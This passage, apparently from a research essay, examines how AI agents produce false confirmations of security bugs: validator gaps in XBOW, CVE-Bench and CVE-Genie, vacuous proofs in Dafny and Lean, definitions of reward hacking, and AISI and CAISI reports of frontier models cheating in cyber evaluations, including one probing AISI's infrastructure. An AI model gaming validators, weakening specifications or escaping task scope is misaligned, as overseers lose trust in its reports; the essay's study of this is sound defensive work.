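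### Source changes that Mozilla permits

Some edits are legitimate even though the failure would not occur without them. Firefox runs website content in sandboxed processes with few privileges, while a parent process has the user's full privileges. An attacker usually needs one bug to take over a content process and another to escape from it into the parent. A researcher looking for escapes can assume the first attack has already succeeded.

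Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that its agent may patch the Firefox source code when building a sandbox escape, provided the modified code runs only in the sandboxed process. In this scenario the attacker can already run arbitrary machine code in that process, so they could make it do anything the patch does. The patch therefore belongs to A, and the counterfactual test leaves it in place.

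One published escape uses messages from a compromised content process to make the parent miscount how many references to an object are still in use, so that the parent uses memory it has already released. An unmodified content process might never send such messages, but the parent has to withstand them anyway. The restriction on where the patch runs is essential because the two kinds of process share much of Firefox's code, and a patch that also removed a check in the parent would break the barrier under test.

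Mozilla applies similar rules to human researchers. Under its *Client Bug Bounty Program*, a sandbox escape that assumes a compromised content process qualifies for the highest reward, up to $20,000. Firefox also isolates certain libraries in a separate sandbox. To test that sandbox, researchers may insert a memory flaw into one of the libraries, but they must then use the flaw to run code outside the sandbox or cause Firefox to make a wrong security decision.

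Whether inserting that flaw counts as tampering depends on what the agent claims. If the agent reported a memory bug in the library, the confirmation would be tampered. If it reported that the sandbox fails to contain a faulty library, the flaw would be a stated premise, and the escape would be the finding. The agent may insert the flaw to test that second claim, but it may not alter the sandbox, because the claim is about the sandbox.

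Mozilla's rewards also depend on how much access the researcher assumed. If a researcher bypasses one of Firefox's listed defences in a test with privileged access, Mozilla puts the finding in a $3,000 category. A bypass without that access earns the ordinary reward for the vulnerability plus 50%. Mozilla does not count messages from a compromised content process as privileged access, because it expects real attackers to send them.

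Two other proofs in Mozilla's sample simulate events outside Firefox. One patches the browser's colour picker to mimic a user choosing a colour, which is otherwise hard to automate. The other imitates a malicious DNS server by intercepting the system functions that Firefox uses to look up internet addresses. Mozilla fixed both underlying bugs, so its developers evidently accepted them as real.

For the colour picker, the counterfactual test would restore the original code and have a person choose the colour. For the DNS bug, it would run a real hostile server. If the failure still occurred, the change had only saved work and had not caused it. The DNS substitution needs more care, because the real system functions might reject a reply that the imitation passes straight to Firefox.

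### Balances and storage in smart-contract tests

A smart contract is a blockchain program that holds and transfers assets. Developers often test contracts with Foundry, a toolkit that runs them on a simulated blockchain. Foundry's *Cheatcodes Reference* documents commands, called cheatcodes, that let a test change balances, stored data, the time and the apparent sender of a transaction. *Cheatcodes Overview* also lists a command that replaces the code at a given address. Some of these commands imitate what an attacker can do, so Foundry can't determine by itself whether a use is legitimate.

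| Test privilege | What it can legitimately stand for | When it becomes tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Set a balance | The attacker's own money or a loan | Nobody could obtain that amount |
| Change the time | Waiting | The contract could not stay in the required state that long |
| Choose the sender | The attacker's own account, or a user's ordinary transaction | The attack requires the owner's account |
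| Write to storage | A state that ordinary transactions could produce | No sequence of transactions leads to that state |
| Replace code | A contract that the attacker would deploy | The replaced code belongs to the target |

Set-up privileges can also distort the result when the starting state is possible. An attacker may be able to take out a flash loan, which the borrower has to repay within the same transaction. If the attack gains G coins with C coins of borrowed capital, and the lender charges a fee rate f, then

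profit = G − f × C

Suppose an attack gains 5 coins and the loan fee is 0.1%. If the attacker needs to borrow 1,000 coins, the loan costs 1 coin and leaves a profit of 4. If the attacker needs 10,000, the loan costs 10 and the attack loses 5. A test that sets the attacker's balance directly would report a gain of 5 in both cases, and would do so even if the attack needed more coins than exist.

*V2E* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that checks reported contract vulnerabilities by having a language model write an attack and then testing whether the attack makes a profit. The model can use cheatcodes to prepare the test, for instance by funding both the attacker and the contract. When checking for profit, the system excludes everything that happened during set-up and any later changes made by cheatcodes, so money that the test gives the attacker doesn't count.

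The researchers defend this practice as common and accepted, and say that it makes proofs simpler and more likely to run. But a profit measured without counting the set-up does not show that an attacker could reach the starting state. When an attack fails, V2E can also change who calls the contract, and the researchers mention paths that only the contract's deployer can trigger. An outsider could not carry out an attack that needs the deployer's account.

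These privileges do not appear to have caused many errors. With GPT-4o, V2E classed 111 of 264 reported vulnerabilities as exploitable, and human experts had independently classed 102 of those 111 as exploitable. The researchers attribute most of the model's misjudgements to missing source code rather than unrealistic set-ups.

Other systems also separate preparation from attack. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents KASS, which puts funding and changes of sender in a set-up function and the attack in another. The prompt in *PoCo* (2025) allows the agent to change balances, senders and time, but instructs it to use realistic contract states and to preserve the original contract logic when fixing compilation errors. Such instructions make the permitted changes clear, though they don't stop an agent from making others.

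The Ethereum Foundation sets a stricter standard in its bug bounty guidance for AI agents. It rejects bugs that require impossible states, such as unrealistic balances or a network with no validators (the participants who confirm transactions). For bugs in how the network updates its state, the starting state must derive from the real network's state. The Foundation also does not accept unit tests alone, a rule that would exclude many proofs that rely on a hand-built value.

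*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 541 past blockchain attacks. The agent's exploit runs on a copy of the real chain from the relevant moment, including its balances, reserves and connections between contracts. The exploit's score depends on the profit recorded in token transfers, relative to a reference profit.

This removes the need to invent a starting state, but the agent still submits a Foundry test and could use it to alter the copy. For example, if the test impersonated a wealthy account and moved its tokens, the transfers would look genuine. The benchmark's prompts list forbidden actions, but Huang and colleagues omit these lists from the paper.

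### What a report has to disclose

A maintainer can apply the counterfactual test only with enough information to reconstruct T, A and B. The author of a report, whether a person or an agent, therefore needs to provide:

- the exact version of the target, how the author built it, and any settings that differ from the shipped ones
- every change to code, stored data, the harness or the browser, and the process or account in which it took effect
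- the attacker's assumed abilities, and the ability or ordinary event that each change represents
- the precise failure and the component where it occurs, so that a reader can check that no change altered that component
- the commands that reproduce the failure, and the result without any change that lies beyond the attacker's abilities.

For the colour picker, the author could do this in a few lines by including the patch, explaining that it stands in for a user choosing a colour, and identifying the code that uses the released memory. A maintainer could then choose a colour by hand in an unmodified build. Without the explanation, the maintainer would see only a modified browser that crashes.

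Existing advice already covers some of this information. Baxevanis recommends recording what produced each piece of evidence, with what context and against which code revision, and using one standard way to build and run the target. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, asks people who submit AI-assisted reports to say which tools the agent was allowed to use, whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning, and how many runs or retries it took. A list of allowed tools shows only what the agent could have changed.

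An agent's own list of changes may also be incomplete, because the agent forgot an early edit or left one out. Comparing the application's files with the originals would reveal an edited function or an extra database entry, but could miss a script the agent placed in an open browser page, which may leave no trace in those files.

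## Validators deceived and specifications weakened

A validator can be wrong even when the agent has changed nothing. Suppose the validator for the picture reader accepts any run that ends with a non-zero exit code as a bug. An agent submits a command that names a missing file, the program exits with code 1, and the validator records a bug. The run was real and the target was unmodified, so rerunning the command on a fresh copy would give the same result.

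A check can be weak because the agent edited it, because the agent wrote it that way, or because someone else left a gap that the agent found. The repair depends on the cause. An operator can undo an edit by restoring the original check, but this doesn't help if the original has the gap. If the agent wrote the check from scratch, there is no original to restore, so someone has to judge whether the check tests the right thing.

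### Three gaps in one validator

XBOW's human-written validator for cross-site scripting opens the web address an agent gives it and watches for a pop-up. In his August 2025 talk, Dolan-Gavitt described three ways agents passed this check when there was no bug.

An address beginning with "javascript:" is itself a script, but the developers had assumed that anything the browser opened would come from the target's server. A validator can enforce this assumption by accepting only "http" or "https" addresses on the target's host, then checking that the pop-up appeared on that host. A list of permitted address types is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because browsers support other types that carry their own content, such as "data:".

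The developers had also switched off the same-origin policy, a browser protection that stops a page on one site from interfering with pages on another. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the model realised that "it could rewrite history". This presumably refers to the browser's history functions, which let a page change its displayed address without loading a new page. Normally the new address must be on the same site. With the protection off, a page on the agent's server could change its address to the target's and then show the pop-up.

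Here the validator relied on the displayed address to show who had served the page. The general fix is to give the validator's browser the same protections as a victim's, and to establish where a page came from using network records that the page's scripts can't alter. Disabling a protection, like deleting a check from the source code, is a change an attacker couldn't make, but here the validator's developers made it. The agent used an opening that was already there, whereas placing a script in the watched browser would have been tampering.

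The last gap came from an exception XBOW made on purpose. Many sites block requests that contain common attack code, such as the pop-up command. To let agents get past these filters, XBOW also accepted a message in the browser's console, a log for developers, as proof. An agent then passed with the message "666". This doesn't show that an attacker's script ran, because ordinary pages write to the console too, sometimes including text from the visitor's request. A search page that logs every query would log "666" for anyone who searched for it.

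A better signal appears only if the script runs. For instance, the validator could insert two random numbers into the agent's attack after submission and require the page to log their product. If the numbers were 211 and 223, a page that runs the input as a script would log 47053, while a page that only repeats the input would log "211*223".

Such gaps are hard to avoid. A stricter validator, without the console exception, would have missed real bugs behind filters, and Dolan-Gavitt describes validator design as a trade-off between false positives and missed vulnerabilities. He considers planted secrets fairly robust because an agent can't easily guess a long random string, but planting one requires access to the target.

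### Shortcuts in CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents attack copies of real web applications with known vulnerabilities. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes fixes for several gaps in the benchmark's grading and how far the agents' scores then fell.

In one type of task, the agent has to make the web application send a request to a server that the application should not contact. The grader originally checked only whether the server had received a request. In a pilot run, an agent based on GPT-4o consistently succeeded at a task that should have required it to build a malicious website. It had contacted the server over the internal network without involving the application. The researchers then changed the server to accept traffic only from the application, which affected three tasks and lowered the agents' success rates by up to 10%.

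Nine other tasks involved time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker makes the database pause and infers its contents from the delays. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, but agents could pass with a SLEEP that never ran. In the researchers' example, the SLEEP is in a condition that the database checks only for users with a certain name, so it doesn't run if no user has that name. The new grader requires the agent to extract data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

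Cheating may not account for all of that drop. In the example query, the SLEEP is outside the quotation marks around the name, so the agent's text had apparently become part of the command. This points to a real injection flaw, though it does not show the data theft the task required. Extracting data is also harder than causing a delay, so some agents may have lost credit for real but incomplete attacks.

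The researchers also fixed simpler errors. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and another had let attackers open the administrator's page without a password. Dolan-Gavitt warns of a similar problem in XBOW's own tests, where agents get many "solves" by logging in as the administrator if developers leave the default passwords in place. Zhu and colleagues also replaced fixed secrets with ones generated at run time, in case a new model had seen the old ones in its training data.

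### When a model writes the check

One validator for cross-site scripting can work on many sites, but other vulnerabilities each need their own check, and writing hundreds by hand is slow. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write these checks. The system starts from a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and its agents rebuild the vulnerable software and write an exploit.

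Another agent then writes a verifier, a Python script that prepares the test, runs the exploit and checks whether it triggered the vulnerability. If it did, the script prints a fixed string called a flag. This agent can read files but can't run commands or change the exploit. An ordinary program runs the verifier and, if the flag does not appear, sends it back to the agent for revision up to five times.

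This loop biases the verifier towards accepting exploits. If an exploit doesn't work, a correct verifier withholds the flag, but the system treats this as an error in the verifier. A verifier that always printed the flag would pass immediately. The system therefore needs its last stage, in which a critic agent reads the verifier and looks for unjustified assumptions and weak tests.

CVE-2024-4340, a flaw in sqlparse, shows what the critic can contribute. sqlparse is a Python library that breaks database queries into their parts. Given thousands of nested brackets, a function in vulnerable versions keeps calling itself until Python raises a RecursionError, which can crash an application that uses the library. The exploit passes sqlparse 10,000 opening brackets followed by 10,000 closing ones.

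The first verifier ran the exploit as a separate program for up to 20 seconds. It printed the flag if

accepted = (exit code ≠ 0) and ("RecursionError" in output)

A script could meet both conditions without using sqlparse by printing "RecursionError" and exiting with code 1. The verifier also did not check the library's version, and it could miss a real error that took longer than 20 seconds to appear.

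After the critic's feedback, the agent wrote a stronger verifier. It requires a version of sqlparse earlier than 0.5.0, the release in which the developers fixed the flaw. It runs the exploit inside its own process to catch the actual error instead of searching for a word, so an exploit can no longer pass just by printing that word. It also requires the error's trace to include the file sqlparse/sql.py.

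The new verifier still has gaps. It compares version numbers as text, so it would accept a future version 0.10.0 as older than 0.5.0. It also runs the exploit in its own process, where a hostile script could replace the verifier's functions. In CVE-Genie, an agent has little opportunity to do this because it writes the exploit before the verifier exists, but an agent that could read the verifier and try again would have more opportunity.

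In a trial with 16 correct exploits, the system produced accurate verifiers for 15, four of which had been improved by the critic's feedback. The researchers used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, for both roles because it was the only model they tried that detected subtle weaknesses in a verifier's logic. They also ran the system without the verifier critic on 15 relatively easy vulnerabilities that the full system reproduced reliably. Correct reproductions fell from 15 to 8, and false ones rose by 47%, which matches the other seven of the 15.

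Even after five rounds of feedback from the critics, the set-up agent sometimes built a simplified mock-up of the project when the software would not install. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, that the critics also rejected some valid work. On a larger set, the system reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities at an average cost of $2.77. Those 428 verdicts rely on verifiers that one model wrote and another reviewed.

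### Proofs that hold whatever the code does

Formal verification proves only what the specification states. A computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, which seems to leave less room for such gaps than running the program on a few inputs. Baxevanis lists empty proofs among the false positives that the Ethereum Foundation's agents keep producing. In these cases, the verifier accepts the proof, but the theorem is trivially true or weaker than the property the team had in mind.

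A specification usually has a precondition, which states what inputs the code may receive, and a postcondition, which states what must be true afterwards. For the picture reader's caption function, let n be the length given in the file and w(n) the number of bytes the function writes. The length field has two bytes, so n can be anything from 0 to 65,535, and the reserved block holds 32 bytes. The specification should be

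for every n: if 0 ≤ n ≤ 65,535, then w(n) ≤ 32

The faulty function writes as many bytes as the file specifies, so w(n) = n. A verifier rejects it because w(40) = 40. There are at least three ways to get the same function accepted.

| Change | What the verifier now checks | Why the faulty function passes |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible precondition | If n < 0 and n > 0, then w(n) ≤ 32 | No number meets the condition, so there is no case to check |
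| Added assumption | Assuming w(n) ≤ 32, w(n) ≤ 32 | The proof takes the conclusion for granted |
| Weaker conclusion | If 0 ≤ n ≤ 65,535, then w(n) ≥ 0 | A count of bytes is never negative |

All three statements are true, and they would still be true if the function wrote a million bytes. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer can write a general form of the added assumption, "assume false". The verifier then accepts whatever comes next, because anything follows from a false statement.

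These examples falsely confirm that the code is safe. An agent hunting for bugs would want to prove the opposite, that some picture file makes the function write more than 32 bytes:

there is a file x such that the reader accepts x and w(length of x) > 32

If an earlier function rejects long captions, this statement is false. But if the agent leaves out "the reader accepts x", a file with n = 40 proves the rest. This is the formal version of calling an internal function with a value that no real input could produce. Adding an assumption would also make the statement provable, but adding an impossible condition would not, because the agent has to show that some file meets it.

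A sound proof can also be about the wrong thing. Baxevanis notes that a machine-checked proof often covers a model of the software, and people only assume that the deployed code matches it. Of the candidate bugs his team's agents find, more survive scrutiny in code that is only assumed to match its model than in mature, heavily audited code.

### What agents do with specifications

Most published measurements cover agents that prove code correct, not agents that prove bugs exist. They show how an agent can satisfy a proof checker without doing the intended work, but they do not measure the rate of false bug reports.

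*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, describes an attempt to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write verified Dafny programs. It defines a "hack rate" for programs that the verifier accepts:

hack rate = P(specification changed or forbidden shortcut used, given that the verifier accepts)

In the first training run, the model received no reward if it altered a precondition or postcondition, or used shortcuts such as "assume false". Its average reward on unseen tasks still rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, where a verified program scores 1 and one that only compiles scores 0.1.

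In the logs for five of these tasks, the model was often exploiting specifications that were already weak. One programming puzzle, Cowbell Packing, required only that the answer be at least zero. The model returned 0 every time, and the verifier accepted it. Since the model left the specification alone and used no forbidden shortcut, this program would not count towards the hack rate. In another task, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program gives the right answer, so the problem is a flaw in the exercise, not a false proof.

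Claude Opus 4.5 then rated a wider set of 2,334 tasks. A new training run in the thesis used the 1,149 tasks whose specifications were reasonably faithful and did not give away too much. The reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower scores do not measure how much of the earlier success came from weak specifications.

Stronger agents also take shortcuts. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write and verify code for 43 software projects in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved more than 85% of the 2,705 specifications. For 14% of the rest, or about 2% of all specifications, the grader rejected the agent's work as cheating.

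Even that figure includes proofs of true statements. Across the experiment, the grader rejected 368 results because they depended on axioms (statements accepted without proof) that it did not allow. The most common cause was a Lean command called native_decide, which runs compiled code instead of having Lean's small core check each step. For one project, GPT-5.5 used it to show that converting each of 58 numbers to a symbol and back gives the original number. The claim is true and Lean permits the command, but the benchmark required a stricter kind of proof.

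Other methods the researchers describe do make a theorem meaningless. An agent can add a definition under which "less than or equal to" is true for any two decimal numbers. The specification's text stays the same, but every comparison in it that uses the new definition becomes trivially true.

The researchers found an even subtler case while developing the benchmark. An agent had to write a function that finds the path with the lowest total weight through a network, and prove that its answers were optimal. For the proof, it defined the function as "the answer that meets the specification". It then attached an ordinary path-finding algorithm for Lean to use when the program ran. The proof was true by definition and had no bearing on the attached algorithm. The algorithm still matched the reference on all 20,440 networks the researchers generated, so testing could not reveal the trick. They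 now reject any submission that attaches separate running code in this way.

The grader counters direct edits by copying only the permitted parts of the agent's work into a fresh version of the project, which restores any specification the agent weakened. This did not remove the path-finding function, because the agent had written it in a permitted place.

Acceptance rates can also mislead when no agent has cheated. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing system for writing Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a property defined in the separate specification.

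The example program in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, and the model copied its form, so the researchers blame the measure rather than the system. The 1.9% figure also counts only references, so it leaves out any meaningful postcondition the model wrote directly into the program. Still, it shows that "verified" can mean little more than that the code is well formed and finishes.

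The researchers' own system requires the missing reference. Even so, on two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but errors in the tests or in translating Dafny to Rust could also contribute.

### Breaking the program on purpose

A good specification should reject a bad program, so one way to test a specification is to break the program and run the verifier again. For the caption function, the intended specification rejects the faulty version and accepts a repaired one that never writes more than 32 bytes. Each of the three altered specifications accepts both versions, which shows that it is too weak without anyone reading the proof.

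Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, automated a version of this test. Their tool makes small changes to a program and keeps the altered versions that still verify. It then runs the original and the altered versions on the same valid inputs. If two of them give different answers, the specification allows both answers, and the tool saves the altered program and the input as evidence that anyone can check. In the researchers' notation, A(x) is the set of outputs that the specification allows for an input x, and

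the specification is weak if A(x) has more than one member for some valid x

One of their example programs calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the result be at least zero. The tool replaced the whole program with "return 0", which still passed verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

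A widely used benchmark, VeriEquivBench, had labelled that specification strong. Silva and colleagues found that among its files with a single function, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People made the same mistake in a hand-labelled benchmark, where the tool disagreed with 20 of 218 labels, 19 of which marked a weak specification as strong. The researchers also cite an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, in which people disabled the protection against handling a request twice and the program still verified.

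Their definition is too strict for many security properties. The intended specification for the caption function allows any count from 0 to 32, so it is weak by this standard, even though it rules out the overflow that matters. For a security property, the altered program should contain the kind of bug that the specification is meant to rule out.

Such a test should also catch the path-finding trick. The proof would still pass if someone replaced the attached algorithm with a faulty one, which would show that it did not depend on the code that runs. The proof about the 58 symbols, which the Vero grader rejected, should fail if someone breaks the conversion, and that would show it does depend on the code.

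Other checks look for particular weaknesses. Silva and colleagues check for impossible preconditions by having Dafny try to prove "false" at the end of their test program. A successful proof means the assumptions contradict one another, but they may still do so if the proof fails, because the verifier can't find every contradiction. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that treats the given specification as fixed and checks whether the agent has changed it or used an empty proof.

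Vempaty and colleagues also tested specifications against examples. One of their checks turns a postcondition into a runnable test that should accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. They applied this and a check on the preconditions to 1,316 programs that had passed the verifier and the hidden tests. Only 535, or 40.7%, passed every check. The rest behaved correctly in testing but had some flaw in their specification or proof.

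None of these tests can show that a specification is complete. A specification for the picture reader might reject a program that writes past the end of the block but accept one that reads past it, and the tests would reveal this only if someone had thought to check for the second bug.

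## Whether false confirmation is specification gaming

Zhao and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both describe their agents' false proofs as reward hacking, a label that suggests a remedy. If an agent submits false proofs because a faulty validator accepts them, repairing the validator should change what the agent does. But if the agent has misread its own evidence, it will keep producing false proofs, though a better validator will reject more of them.

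### Two definitions

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition doesn't mention the agent's intent. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to the way people specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

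Specification gaming is usually called reward hacking when the measure being gamed is a reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term for exploits of any reward or measurement mechanism, which would include a validator.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a rule for how an agent behaves. Let J_true(π) be the average reward by the standard the operator cares about, and J_proxy(π) the average reward by the standard the operator measures. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

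J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, some change of behaviour raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

In an invented example, an honest agent finds a real bug in one run out of five, and the validator accepts each proof. Its true reward (real bugs per run) and its proxy reward (acceptances per run) are both 0.2. A tampering agent edits the target in every run, so it finds no real bugs but gets one acceptance per run. Switching from honesty to tampering raises the proxy reward from 0.2 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 0.2 to 0, so the rewards are hackable.

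If the validator catches a share c of tampered proofs, tampering yields 1 − c acceptances per run. When honest search succeeds in one run in five, tampering yields more acceptances until c reaches 0.8. On a harder target, where honest search succeeds once in a hundred runs, the validator would have to catch 99% of tampered proofs to remove that advantage.

An agent could also search honestly and tamper only when it finds nothing. With the original validator, it would get one acceptance and 0.2 real bugs per run. Four in five of its accepted proofs would be false, but it would find as many real bugs as the honest agent, so the true reward wouldn't fall and the formal condition wouldn't be met. If the true reward also included a penalty of 0.1 for the time spent reading each false report, it would fall from 0.2 to 0.12, and the condition would be met.

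The definition is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may follow any policy, including random mixtures, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any real validator is therefore hackable in principle. The proof does not establish whether a particular agent will find or use the weakness.

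### The argument that agents are gaming the validator

The basic argument has three premises:

1. The operator wants proofs of real bugs in the unmodified target.
2. The operator measures success by whether a validator accepts the proof.
3. A false confirmation can win acceptance without a real bug.

An accepted false confirmation therefore satisfies the literal measure but misses the intended outcome, whether the agent exploited a weak check or changed the target. This is specification gaming as Krakovna and colleagues define it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from under-constrained environments, and notes that the two overlap. XBOW's console message was a flawed signal because ordinary pages could produce it, while the environment of Lyu's agent was under-constrained because the agent could edit the database directly.

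The premises don't hold in every case. People, not an automatic validator, judged the invented crash reports sent to curl. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the ordinary coding agents in their comparison tend to game the task, but those agents had no validator to exploit while they worked, because the researchers inspected the proofs by hand afterwards. When a validator rejects a false proof, the agent has not satisfied the measure, so the proof is at most a failed attempt at gaming.

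Even where all three premises hold, they show specification gaming only in a weak sense. That sense would include Dolan-Gavitt's agent, which mistook its own password file for the server's, if a validator had accepted the file. People who call a false proof gaming usually make the stronger claim that the agent produced it because it would pass, but there are at least four other possible causes.

### Other explanations for a false proof

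The agent may falsely remember a run that never happened. Language models produce plausible text, and a sanitizer report plausibly follows a description of an overflow. This explains crash output that no run produced, including output written for human readers. It doesn't explain why an agent would write a script into a database, which requires working commands suited to a particular application.

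An agent that falsely confirms a bug may have misread a real result. When Lyu and colleagues let their agent judge its own work, it often fetched a page, saw its attack script in the returned text, and reported success, although no browser had run the script. The returned text showed only that the application had repeated the input.

False confirmations may also result from vague instructions. An agent told to "make the program crash" has followed its instructions if it crashes a debug build. Some edits to the target are legitimate, such as those Mozilla's rules allow for sandbox escapes, so an agent can't always infer which edits are forbidden.

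Finally, the prompt may presuppose that a bug exists. The coding agents that Zhao and colleagues tested could answer that a valid proof was impossible, but they rarely did so even for false reports, so the lack of an honest option was not the cause. But each task gave the agent a report asserting a bug and asked the agent to prove it. In the full AnyPoC system, the same models first had to check the report's facts, and that step alone rejected an average of 62.5 of the 96 false reports. This figure is somewhat inflated because AnyPoC had already rejected half of those reports once, but it suggests that the framing of the task matters a great deal.

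### How to tell the explanations apart

A good experiment would change only the validator. The same agent would search the same targets with the same instructions, and the validator would have a known gap in half of the runs. The agent would need a way to discover the gap, such as reading the validator's code or trying again after a rejection.

Researchers should count all the false proofs the agent submits, not just those the validator accepts, because a weaker validator accepts more false proofs even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the agent is gaming the validator, it should submit more false proofs when the validator has a gap, and those proofs should exploit that gap. If researchers close one gap and open another, the type of false proof should change too.

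| Explanation | Change that should affect false proofs most | Evidence to look for in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the validator | Opening or closing a gap | Actions suited to that gap |
| Invented memory | Supplying the real output again before the agent reports | No run that matches the report |
| Misreading | Making the tools' output clearer | A real run and a wrong conclusion |
| Vague instructions | Stating what the agent may not do | A prohibited method that stops once the rule is explicit |
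| Presupposed bug | Asking whether there is a bug, not asking for proof of one | Little effort to disprove the report |

In the closest published result, by Lyu and colleagues, an agent made 6 false reports when it judged its own findings and 101 when a simple browser check judged them instead. However, the self-judging agent also stopped earlier, and the researchers tested only one model. The source of the false reports also changed, from misread page text to edits of the database and files, a change that misreading alone would not explain.

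Repeated attempts make the causes harder to separate. Suppose an agent never tries to exploit anything, but each attempt has a 5% chance of containing an honest mistake that happens to pass. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

An operator who keeps whichever attempt passes would collect many false proofs from this agent. The process as a whole exploits the validator, although the agent did not intend any single attempt to do so.

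An agent might also have learned to game checks during training and still behave that way where no check exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites research in which training on low-stakes reward hacks carried over to new ones. If that happened here, closing the gap during the experiment might have little effect, which would look like evidence against gaming.

### Cheating in government cyber evaluations

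The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have looked for cheating in tests of AI agents' hacking ability. The tests used tasks with intended solutions, not live searches for unknown bugs.

In the tasks that AISI examined in July 2026, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment, by methods such as exploiting a vulnerability. Each task has a defined scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope or breaks the rules to reach the goal by an unintended route. A language model checked the full record of each run for such actions. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had found. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

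All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating from AISI's charts: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

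Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. A flag obtained in these ways is the correct string, but like a tampered confirmation, it does not show that the model exploited the intended vulnerability.

The tasks had rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat, so a total lack of instructions can't explain the results. In some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which rules out a simple misreading. Misunderstood rules may still explain other runs. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. AISI reports no comparison between stricter and looser instructions, so its study does not measure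 how much clearer rules would help.

The absence of a plan to cheat in an agent's written reasoning is weak evidence that it didn't cheat. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning trace in 87% of its cheating cases, because it adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action.

The case most like a bug hunt arose by accident, when AISI misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. An agent searching a program that has no bug is in a similar position, because it can succeed only with a false proof. CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading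 models cheated in most cases. Cheating rates on solvable tasks may therefore underestimate how often agents cheat when searching well-tested software.

CAISI used several language models to look for cheating in logs from its past evaluations (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). It gave the models each transcript, a list of known cheating methods, and information about the intended solution. CAISI reported cases in which the models' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10, and people checked every instance of successful cheating.

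Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced a successful solution in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and in at least 4.80% of logs from an internal version of CVE-Bench. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap a server in an infinite loop. According to CAISI, it instead sent endless random data until the server stopped responding. GPT-4o passed because the grader checked only whether the server had become unresponsive.

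Vague instructions are a serious rival explanation for this case. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the earlier prompt did not tell models they had to use the specified vulnerability. CAISI has since added that rule and a warning that a generic attack of this kind will count as a failure. It reports that better prompts reduced false alarms from its transcript reviewers, but gives no figure for the prompts' effect on cheating.

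Unsuccessful attempts were more common than successful ones. Some models edited their local copy of the target's source code to remove protections, which had no effect on the remote server they were attacking. CAISI presumes they were trying to change the server's code. They may also have been experimenting, since CAISI had given them the copy for local testing.

### When the validator's verdict is a training reward

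Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. If the reward is a validator's verdict, training strengthens whatever behaviour led the validator to accept a false proof.

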